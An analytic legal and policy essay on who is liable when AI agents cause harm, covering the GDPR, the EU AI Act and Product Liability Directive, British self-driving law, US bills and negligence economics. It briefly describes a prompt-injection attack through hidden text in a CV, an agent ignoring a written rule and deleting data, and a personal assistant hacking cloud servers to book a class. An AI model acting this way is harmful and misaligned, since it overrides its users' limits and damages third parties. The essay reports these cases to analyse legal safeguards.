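Article 35 requires a controller to assess in advance the impact of any processing likely to create a high risk to people. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the planned safeguards. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator before processing starts. Negligence law has no equivalent, since a firm that has taken reasonable care can impose the remaining risk on other people without consulting anyone.

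According to the AEPD, whether the use of an agent requires an impact assessment depends largely on what the agent does. The same agent might need one for sorting patients but not for booking meeting rooms. If an agent is about to take over work that already has an impact assessment, the AEPD says that the controller should review that assessment.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is one example, while recommending a news article usually isn't significant enough. The controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view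 and contest the decision.

Article 22 is the closest the GDPR comes to a rule based on autonomy. The precautions under Articles 24, 25 and 32 depend on risk, so better test results can justify fewer of them. But Article 22 applies however accurate the agent is, so removing a person from a significant decision triggers the restriction even if that person made more mistakes than the agent.

A controller might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person act on it. The Court of Justice addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a credit information agency. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it had supplied a number, while the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score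 is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain the score properly, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had reached it.

The UK has since relaxed its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets controllers make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. Strict limits remain for special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

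The European Commission proposed a smaller change to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The original article applies in the EU until an amendment takes effect.

| | EU, original Article 22 | EU, the Commission's proposal | UK, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a controller may decide automatically | If necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or with explicit consent | On the same three grounds, but a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it | On most legal bases, with safeguards |
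| Special category data | Only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest | No change | Only with explicit consent, or for a contract or under a law if there is also a substantial public interest |
| What the person can do | Ask for human intervention, respond, contest the decision | No change | The same, and the controller must give information about the decision |

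### Compensation and presumed fault

Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by an infringement of the regulation. A controller can escape liability only by proving that it bears no responsibility for the event that caused the damage. In *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein*, decided in December 2023, a medical assessment service had processed health data about one of its own employees, who sued for compensation. Houthoff's *Article 82 GDPR* (2024) reads the ruling as making fault a condition of liability, which courts presume unless the controller proves otherwise.

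A week earlier, in the Bulgarian case, the court had mentioned only an infringement, damage and a causal link as conditions for compensation. Conflict of Laws, a website on private international law, points out this tension. The court has since repeated that liability depends on fault and that the controller bears the burden of proof. Liability is therefore not strict, but it is closer to strict liability than ordinary negligence is.

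A controller can't rebut the presumption just by blaming an employee. In the CJEU's *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), a German lawyer told a legal database company to stop using his data for marketing. It sent him two more leaflets by name, then a third after he complained. The company said it had a system for handling objections and an employee had probably failed to follow instructions. The CJEU held that this was not enough, because a controller must make sure its employees apply its instructions correctly. To escape liability, the company would have had to prove that no breach of its own data protection duties had caused the damage.

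The court was discussing people who act under a controller's authority, so the ruling doesn't apply directly to software. But if a controller can't avoid liability by blaming an employee who disobeyed instructions, it probably can't do so by blaming an AI agent. Showing that an agent ignored a written rule, as Crane did after the PocketOS deletion, wouldn't settle whether the company should have relied on a written rule at all.

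The result resembles vicarious liability, but a court only has to decide whether the controller infringed the regulation, not whether software can commit a wrong. How much the controller's care matters depends on the provision. A controller with appropriate security complies with Article 32 even if hackers get in. The right to stop marketing doesn't depend on reasonable efforts in the same way, so sending the leaflets was itself an infringement. If an agent keeps emailing people who have objected, its deployer will struggle to prove that it was in no way responsible.

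Claimants also avoid some of the obstacles in negligence. They don't have to establish a duty of care, because the regulation imposes duties on the controller. Purely financial loss counts as damage, and distress or a well-founded fear of misuse can too. If a controller and a processor are both responsible for the same damage, the claimant can recover all of it from either, and the two then divide the cost.

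But the claimant still has to prove that she suffered damage and that the infringement caused it. The damage doesn't have to be serious, but compensation covers only the actual damage and doesn't increase because the controller behaved badly. When each victim has lost little, fines are likely to matter more to the controller than compensation. Fines for violating the basic principles or people's rights can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

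These rulings don't bind British courts, which have been free to depart from the Court of Justice's new decisions since the end of 2020. British courts may still take the rulings into account, and the UK provisions on accountability and compensation remain similar to the EU's.

### An agent that sorts job applications

Suppose the management firm advertises for caretakers and receives 600 applications. It first uses an agent to summarise and rank them, and a personnel manager decides whom to interview. The following year, the firm lets the agent reject the weaker applicants and email them itself.

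| Duty | The agent ranks and the manager decides | The agent rejects applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Controller, Article 4(7) | The firm | The firm |
| Accountability, Article 5(2) | Show that the agent uses relevant and accurate data | Also show why the firm gave it the power to reject |
| Precautions, Articles 24, 25 and 32 | Limit its access, test its rankings, read a sample of low-ranked applications | Test the rejections too, delay the emails so that someone can stop them, watch for patterns of error |
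| Impact assessment, Article 35 | Probably required | Review it before the change |
| Automated decisions, Article 22 | Not covered if the manager really decides | Covered |
| Compensation, Article 82 | The firm must disprove fault | The same, without a manager's judgment to rely on |

The firm probably needs an impact assessment even while the manager makes the decisions. Article 35 requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, and unlike Article 22, it applies even when those decisions aren't solely automated.

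Letting the agent send rejections also makes an attack more dangerous. An applicant can hide instructions in a CV, in white text on white, telling the agent to rank him first or to send him other people's applications. The AEPD recommends a "Rule of 2" as a minimum safeguard. Without human supervision, an agent should do no more than two of the following three things: read material from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive information, and act automatically. The ranking agent already reads strangers' CVs and has access to personal data, so it does all three once it can send emails by itself. The firm can't remove the personal data, because the CVs consist of it, so it would have to keep a person in charge of the rejections or find a reliable way to remove hidden instructions.

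In the EU, the firm would also have trouble finding a legal ground for automatic rejections. European regulators accept in their guidelines that automated shortlisting may be necessary when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications. A manager could review this firm's 600 in 30 hours, at three minutes each, so it is hard to call automation necessary. Consent is a weak ground because someone who needs a job can't easily refuse. The Commission's proposal would help the firm, since it would no longer matter that a person could have made the decision. The firm would still have to show that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract.

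In the UK, the firm could let the agent reject applicants if the firm told them about the decisions and let them respond, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. But the firm would have to make sure the agent didn't use special category data. The ICO warns that agents may infer such data while pursuing a goal that doesn't require it. If the agent treated a two-year gap in a CV as a sign of illness and marked the applicant down for it, the decision could fall under the stricter rules for special category data.

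Automated decisions may have begun before the change of setting. Suppose that in the first year the manager read only the top 20 applications on the agent's list and interviewed those people. The ranking alone then determined that the other 580 applicants would not be interviewed. The SCHUFA case involved a score that one company supplied to another, but its reasoning suggests that those 580 applicants were already subject to an automated decision. If the firm had bought the ranking as a service, the supplier might have been making the decision too.

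### Where data protection law stops

The GDPR doesn't cover the bookseller whose shop floods, because her stock was damaged by a command to the heating system, not by the use of personal data. If the same agent sends a tenant's medical details to the wrong person, the tenant has a right to compensation and the firm has to disprove fault. A deployer can therefore face a stricter standard for a small privacy loss than for a large physical one, which falls under ordinary negligence, even when the same lack of supervision caused both. The regulation also protects only living people, so a company that loses money to a wrong payment can't claim under it.

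The GDPR also doesn't apply to individuals who process data for purely personal or household activities, so Alice would probably not be a controller when her assistant books a class. The company that supplies the assistant could still have duties for its own processing. The exemption becomes harder to rely on when an agent accesses other people's systems or publishes their data, as hers did.

The rules on automated decisions have a different weakness, because a controller can try to avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the agent proposes. A manager who confirms 580 rejections in an hour spends about six seconds on each. The applicants don't get a real review, and if the firm's claim that a human made the decisions is accepted, they also lose the right to demand one. Experiments with approval requests have shown that people who supervise agents often accept harmful proposals they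 are supposed to check.

The AEPD asks whether a human reviewer has the authority to change the outcome, the training to assess it, the relevant information, enough time for each decision, and freedom from pressure to agree. These questions make it harder to present a token review as human supervision. The AEPD also warns against shifting responsibility for a badly designed process onto the supervisor. The reviewer does not have to reverse some decisions, since an accurate agent may give a careful reviewer little to correct.

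Applicants can rarely tell whether anyone read their application, so enforcement depends largely on whether regulators and courts ask for records. The firm should have these records because it must be able to demonstrate compliance. A log showing that the manager opened the applications, spent several minutes on the doubtful ones and reinstated 15 people would be good evidence that she made the decisions, but if it showed 580 approvals in an hour, that would be good evidence that the agent made them.

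## Statutes and bills that tie liability to autonomy

The GDPR requires a business to justify a machine's decisions about people, but it doesn't settle who pays when a machine causes an accident. Britain has settled this in advance for self-driving cars by moving responsibility from the person inside to an insurer and a company as the car takes over the driving. Most statutes and bills on AI agents are less complete. Some require more precautions under the ordinary standard of care, a few would make somebody liable without fault, and hardly any set a stricter standard of care.

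### Self-driving cars in Britain

SAE International, an engineering organisation, grades vehicles from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. A level 3 car drives itself in some conditions and prompts the driver to take over when necessary. A level 4 car doesn't need a person to take over, but it drives itself only in certain conditions, such as within a mapped part of a city.

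Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a single threshold for autonomy. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel this way safely and legally. The safety principles for authorisation must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

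A person in the driving seat while an authorised car drives itself is the "user-in-charge". They generally commit no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over if the car signals them to do so with enough notice. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to a regulator for how the car drives. The government planned to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

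An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then recover that money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An owner who skips an update they know is critical to safety can lose their own cover, but the insurer must still pay a stranger the car injures.

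The 2018 Act therefore makes the insurer pay without fault, while the 2024 Act reduces the user's responsibility as the car's autonomy rises. Victims don't lose out, because Parliament put an insurer and an authorised company in the user's place. A deployer who cited these Acts to argue that it is less responsible for an unsupervised agent would have to show who had taken over that responsibility, and nobody has done so for most agents.

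### Two American crashes

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone, and the board gave her inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor oversight of its safety drivers and its lack of measures against the complacency that automation produces. Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months before the crash.

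Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, so no court decided how much responsibility the company bore. This is why the case is often cited as an example of a moral crumple zone.

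In *Benavides v Tesla*, a jury divided the responsibility between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a level 2 system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much.

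In August 2025 the federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

Neither driver would have had the British immunity, because each had to keep watching the road. The Florida verdict is a better guide than the Arizona prosecution to how a court might treat a supervised agent, because the jury held the driver mostly responsible without excusing Tesla, which had relied on him to pay attention. But the claims against Tesla concerned defective design and inadequate warnings, so its position is closest to that of an agent's developer. A business that has one employee watch an agent is more like Uber. It hires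 the supervisor and decides how much she must watch, and a decision to remove a second supervisor could be evidence of its own negligence.

### Why these grades fit software agents less well

Driving is a single task, and courts have long experience of judging how well a person should do it. An agent may answer tenants and pay invoices on the same day. The government can authorise a type of car for particular conditions, but a deployer can change an agent's job, permissions and supervision within minutes, and the developer may replace the model overnight.

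The British dividing line would also be hard to apply to AI agents. A driver either has to watch the road or doesn't, but with an agent, an employee may approve the large payments, glance at a log of the small ones the next morning, and leave the emails to a second AI model that checks for dangerous actions. A statute would have to specify which of these counts as monitoring. It would also need rules for an agent whose supervisor is asleep, as Alice was when her assistant needed the document. The car can signal for help from the person in the driving seat and, if nobody responds, try to stop safely. Alice's assistant carried on, although stopping would have been safe because the only consequence would have been a missed class.

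Another difference is that drivers already had to insure their cars, so Parliament could extend an existing system. Deployers have no general obligation to insure against what their agents do.

A similar scheme could still work for a narrow job with well-understood dangers. Before authorising a heating agent for apartment buildings, a regulator could test it in thousands of simulated frosts, and the law could require landlords to insure against burst pipes that damage their neighbours' property. A general-purpose assistant would be much harder to authorise this way, because the regulator would have no settled list of tasks to test.

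### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm, including private users such as Alice. Defendants can still raise other defences and, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, meaning other people's share of the blame.

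If the bookseller sues the management firm in California, the firm can't defend itself by arguing that the agent turned off the heating on its own initiative. It can still argue that a reasonable firm would not have foreseen the mistake, or that the developer was mostly to blame.

The permitted and forbidden arguments can rely on the same facts. If the cloud provider sued Alice, she could not plead that her assistant decided to hack the servers, but she could argue that nobody would expect an assistant to commit a crime to book a class. A judge would have to let the jury hear how surprising the agent's behaviour was without treating its independence as an excuse. The ban on the forbidden argument matters most against defendants who present an agent as a separate wrongdoer, as Air Canada did with its chatbot.

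AB 316 doesn't raise the standard of care or remove the need to prove fault. It fits best with the view that reasonable care requires more precautions for a riskier agent, because it stops a deployer from using the agent's autonomy to avoid the question of whether it took reasonable care. Baker McKenzie expects that familiar rules about defective products, component parts and failures to warn will play a large part in Californian cases, and it advises companies to document who is responsible for what.

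Federal contract law has had a comparable rule since 2000. The E-SIGN Act covers "electronic agents", programs that can act without a person reviewing what they do. A contract isn't invalid merely because such a program made it, provided the program's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Congress left courts to decide when an action is attributable. In a dispute like the one over Sebastian Heyneman's sponsorship deal, that could depend on what authority he gave the agent and how the agent presented that authority to the organisers.

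### Colorado's duty of care

In 2024, Colorado went further than California and wrote a duty of care into its AI Act. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan. Courts would presume that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it had followed the Act's rules on risk management, impact assessments and notices to consumers.

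The Act imposed the ordinary standard of care and spelled out some of the precautions. Autonomy made little difference, since software could be high-risk whether it rejected applicants itself or only ranked them for a manager. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act, so it gave rejected applicants no new right to sue.

The legislature postponed the Act's effective date to June 2026. SB 189, passed in 2026, reportedly removed the duty of care. Removing it would not affect claims like the bookseller's, because the duty concerned discrimination and she would sue for ordinary negligence.

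### Deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the clearest example of a statute that ties precautions to autonomy. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Depending on the circumstances, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it.

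Article 26 sets out what deployers must do. They have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights;
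- keep the logs they control for at least six months.

A deployer that violates these duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Private individuals who use AI for personal purposes are not deployers under the Act, so Alice has none of these duties.

These articles require more precautions for a more autonomous system, but only if the system is classified as high-risk, which depends mainly on its use. The management firm's agent for sorting job applications would qualify because recruitment is on the Act's list and the agent evaluates individuals. The heating agent probably would not. The list covers safety components in the supply of heating, but only as critical infrastructure, which is unlikely to include one landlord's thermostats. The firm could therefore leave its heating agent unsupervised all winter without having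 any duty under Article 26.

The EU postponed these duties in 2026. They now apply to the listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. They apply to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation, although a violation may help them prove fault under national law.

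### Defective software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took every reasonable precaution. The victim of an AI agent must still prove that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

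When a court judges whether a product is defective, the directive also requires it to consider the effect of any ability to go on learning after release. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Not having expected the behaviour is therefore a poor defence, though manufacturers in most countries can still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

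The directive mostly binds developers. A deployer counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into use or on the market. Retraining the model might qualify as such a modification, but switching off an approval step probably would not if the developer supplied that setting.

Under the directive, a tenant whose own furniture is ruined by the flood could claim against the maker of a defective heating agent. The bookseller could not, because the directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. Companies can't claim under it, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the misdirected payments.

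The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output in some cases, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. These rules would have made claims easier to prove without changing the standard of care. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European who wants compensation from a careless deployer must therefore rely on national law, except where the GDPR applies.

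### The American debate in autumn 2026

The Trump administration preferred lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that AI would be safest if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). In March the administration had sounded more protective of developers. The Fulcrum describes a "light-touch" federal framework under which developers would not be responsible for other people's misuse of their tools and Congress would avoid open-ended liability. The two positions are compatible if "misuse" covers only deliberate human wrongdoing. A developer could then be liable when its agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack.

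Relying on existing law leaves open who would pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who is liable for a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. On 9 October a White House task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", and threatened unspecified consequences.

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires intent, so it is poorly suited to cases where an agent does something its company didn't intend. Nor can anyone sue under it for the negligent design of software, the claim Hugging Face might want to bring against a developer. The Act is more useful when a company intends what its agent does. Amazon used it against Perplexity, whose browser agent entered password-protected parts of Amazon's site with customers' permission.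 According to Baker McKenzie, the trial court found Amazon likely to succeed and rejected the argument that an agent automatically has its user's authority to enter a site. The court's order against Perplexity is on hold during an appeal.

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that lawmakers and lawyers have disagreed about whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Federal Trade Commission's powers over business, or a new statute. Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to the law intended to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

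Members of Congress put forward two proposals within a week of a 30 September Senate hearing on rogue agents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his party. On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act.

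The Hawley–Murphy bill would amend the CFAA and create criminal and civil liability. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. The test for operators, who would usually be the deployers, involves knowledge and recklessness, but the report does not make clear whether recklessness alone would be enough.

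For developers, this is close to ordinary negligence with the threat of prison added. The agent's ability to hack triggers the duty, but its autonomy would affect which safeguards were reasonable. If the company that sold Alice her assistant counted as a developer, it would struggle to defend a safeguard that the assistant could ignore. Alice would probably not be liable, since at worst she was careless. The same would be true of a business that carelessly gave an agent too much access, so the bill would leave most claims against deployers to existing law.

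Stanciuc explains that Trahan's draft would make developers liable for harm by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue. But a deployer's choices often contribute to the harm. The developer of the heating agent did not decide to leave it unsupervised during a frost, and would want a way to recover part of any damages from the firm that did.

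According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended at the hearing that deployers as well as developers be strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. He also suggested letting victims of agents' cyberattacks sue both for their losses. His strict liability rule depends on the severity of the harm, so a hospital patient injured because an agent had disabled the computers could rely on it, but a company that lost only data could not.

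Congress already had other drafts before it. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) describes the AI LEAD Act, and the firm's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) covers the Trump America AI Act.

| Proposal | Who would be bound | Basis of liability | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
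| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Developers, and deployers who modify a system without authorisation or misuse it | Defective design, failure to warn, broken warranties, strict liability | Payment without fault for some claims against developers |
| Trump America AI Act (draft, March 2026) | Developers and deployers | Failure to take care to prevent foreseeable harm | Ordinary care, which requires more precautions as risk grows |
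| Hawley–Murphy bill (October 2026) | Developers and operators | Missing safeguards for developers, knowledge or recklessness for operators | Ordinary care for developers, a weaker duty for operators |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Developers | Harm by their agents | Payment without fault |
| Ohm's recommendation (September 2026) | Developers and deployers | Death or serious injury from an AI-related cyber incident | Payment without fault |

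The AI LEAD Act would let a deployer ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available to be sued and able to pay. That makes sense when a flaw in the model caused the harm, but less sense when the deployer's own misuse did, because the deployer could leave the case while the developer argued about a decision it never made.

None of these proposals would set a stricter standard of care for deployers. Senator Mark Warner's bill comes closer in one respect. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that he wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents operate like fiduciaries, who must act loyally in the interests of the people they serve. This duty would protect Alice from an assistant that secretly favoured its maker's partners. It would not protect the cloud provider, and an assistant that put its user's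 interests first might even have more reason to get her into the class.

In early October it was unclear whether Senators Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had, LaCasse wrote that they planned to, and Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, said only that they had announced it. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

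## What each liability rule leads deployers to do

Legal scholars disagree about whether deployers should be liable for harm caused by their AI agents only when they were careless (negligence) or regardless of fault (strict liability). A deployer may take the same precautions under either rule, since both give it a reason to prevent harm that is cheap to prevent. The choice of rule has more effect on how much the deployer uses its agents, because only strict liability makes it pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care.

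### Care and activity level

The economist Steven Shavell distinguished two things that determine how much harm people do. Care is how safely they perform each task, and activity level is how many tasks they perform. A driver can endanger pedestrians less by slowing down (more care) or by making fewer trips (a lower activity level).

Negligence law mostly regulates how carefully people act. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger more pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury hold him liable just for choosing that route. If he had to pay for every accident he caused, he would take the longer route only when the view was worth more to him than the added risk.

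The firm whose agent makes payments faces the same incentives. It reviews the 500 largest payments under either rule. Negligence law requires this review, and under strict liability the firm does it because it costs 1,500 euros and saves 6,000 euros in compensation.

Under negligence, other people bear the remaining 14,000 euros of expected losses a year, so the firm can double its payments without counting the extra 14,000 euros of harm. Under strict liability, the firm must pay for that extra harm if it expands, assuming the law lets people claim for purely financial losses. Vicarious liability would have the same effect for most of that harm.

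### When a careful deployer does more harm than good

Suppose a task is worth €6,000 to a deployer and would cause €12,000 of expected harm to other people. A €1,000 precaution would reduce the expected harm to €7,000. Negligence law requires the precaution because it costs less than the €5,000 of expected harm it prevents.

| | Deployer under negligence | Deployer under strict liability | Society |
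|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the task | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cost of the precaution | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Remaining harm | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| **Result** | **5** | **−2** | **−2** |
| Benefit to outsiders, if any | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Result with that benefit** | **5** | **−2** | **2** |

Under negligence, the deployer takes the precaution, runs the task and gains 5, while society as a whole loses 2. Under strict liability, the deployer would lose 2, so it doesn't run the task. If the task also gave outsiders a benefit of 4 that they didn't pay for, society would gain 2. The deployer still wouldn't run it under strict liability, because it would pay for all the harm and receive only part of the benefit.

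Suppose the deployer has many such tasks, which differ only in how much they are worth to it. Under negligence, it runs every task worth more than 1, and under strict liability only those worth more than 8. Counting the outside benefit, society gains from those worth more than 4. Negligence therefore allows some harmful tasks, those worth between 1 and 4, while strict liability prevents some useful ones, those worth between 4 and 8. Which rule does more harm overall depends on how many tasks fall into each range, which can't be worked out from theory.

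A subsidy could solve the problem in principle. Shavell and Weil both favour combining strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders. In the example, a payment of 4 for each task would turn the deployer's loss of 2 into a gain of 2. A general grant would not have this effect, because the firm would still lose 2 on each task. Ramakrishnan doubts that legislatures will create subsidies this precise, or that officials could administer them for technology with so many uses.

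Herbosch suggests reducing liability to reflect benefits to others, or moving part of the cost to insurance schemes or public funds. If the deployer paid only three-sevenths of the harm, it would run the task and gain 2. But victims would bear the rest unless someone else compensated them, and the deployer would have less reason to be careful. If the precaution cost 3, it would be worth taking because it prevents harm of 5, but the deployer would skip it because it would save only about 2.1 in liability.

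How much outside benefits matter depends on who uses the agent and for what. Ramakrishnan's argument about them concerns developers of general-purpose models, which have very widespread benefits. A landlord's heating agent mainly benefits the landlord and its tenants, who can pay for the service through their rent. Doctors may learn things from a hospital's diagnostic agent that help patients elsewhere, so the argument against strict liability is stronger for the hospital.

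### Autonomy as care or as activity

A deployer's choice of how much autonomy to give an agent is a matter of care if a court can observe and judge it, and a matter of activity level otherwise. If logs show that an employee checked the heating agent once a week, and tests show that daily checks would have caught most errors, a court can decide whether weekly checks were reasonable. If there are no logs, or nobody can say how often a reasonable firm would check, the deployer can increase autonomy without much fear of a negligence claim. Courts are also unlikely to ask whether the firm needed an agent at all, or whether it should have run 20 agents instead of 200.

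Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts in negligence cases consider how carefully someone did something, but not whether they should have done it at all. If he runs someone over in his SUV, the court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to be equally reluctant to ask whether a company should have built or deployed a powerful AI system. In a later manuscript, he argues that negligence can't deal with failures that no known precaution would have prevented.

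Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find an activity itself negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if doing so creates a substantial risk.

This reply works best in extreme cases. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts defer to social norms about everyday activities such as driving, and argues that no such norm excuses releasing a dangerous model. But running an office agent overnight is becoming an everyday activity. If 10,000 businesses each use a fairly safe agent heavily, the total harm could be large, and negligence law would do little about it because no court would call any one of them careless.

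### Four rules compared

The table shows what economic theory predicts for a deployer that knows the law, can pay damages and wants to keep its costs down. Presumed fault is negligence with the burden of proof reversed, as in data protection law. Vicarious liability here refers to Huberman's proposal, under which the deployer pays if its agent does worse than a careful person would have.

| Choice | Negligence | Presumed fault | Vicarious liability | Strict liability |
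|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | As much as a court would require | The same, but favouring precautions it can prove | Whatever cheaply prevents mistakes a careful person would avoid | Whatever costs less than the harm it prevents |
| Autonomy | Drops checks that a court wouldn't require | Drops a check once it can prove that doing so is reasonable | Keeps checks that cheaply catch such mistakes | Keeps checks that prevent more harm than they cost |
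| Record-keeping | Keeps records that show care, but may avoid investigating risks | Keeps thorough records, since gaps count against it | Keeps records that could show a careful person would have done the same | Needs few records for its defence |
| Nominal human reviewers | Useful if courts accept approvals as evidence of care | Useful only if approvals are enough to prove care | Little use | Little use |
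| Choice of vendor | One that is easy to defend in court | One that supplies test results | One whose agent rarely does worse than a careful person, or that shares the cost | One whose agent does least harm for its price, or that shares the cost |
| Scale of use | Too much if the residual risk is large | Slightly less, since it will lose some cases it can't disprove | Less again, since it pays for many accidents despite taking care | Least, and too little if outsiders benefit enough |

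Strict liability and negligence give a firm different incentives to hire a nominal reviewer. Suppose the payments firm can pay someone 5,000 euros a year to click "approve" on almost everything, and she catches 5 percent of the errors. If expected losses are 20,000 euros, she prevents 1,000 euros of harm. Under strict liability, the firm would not hire her. Under negligence, it would if her approvals reduced its expected legal bill by more than 5,000 euros. A court can remove the incentive to hire her by asking how many errors she catches.

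Getting deployers to keep records is harder. A deployer that investigates its agent's errors can use the results to show that it took care, but Ramakrishnan warns that the same results can help a claimant prove causation and show that the company knew of the danger. In the United States, that knowledge can lead to punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and are paid on top of compensation. Presumed fault gives deployers a reason to keep records, because a deployer without them will struggle to prove that it took care.

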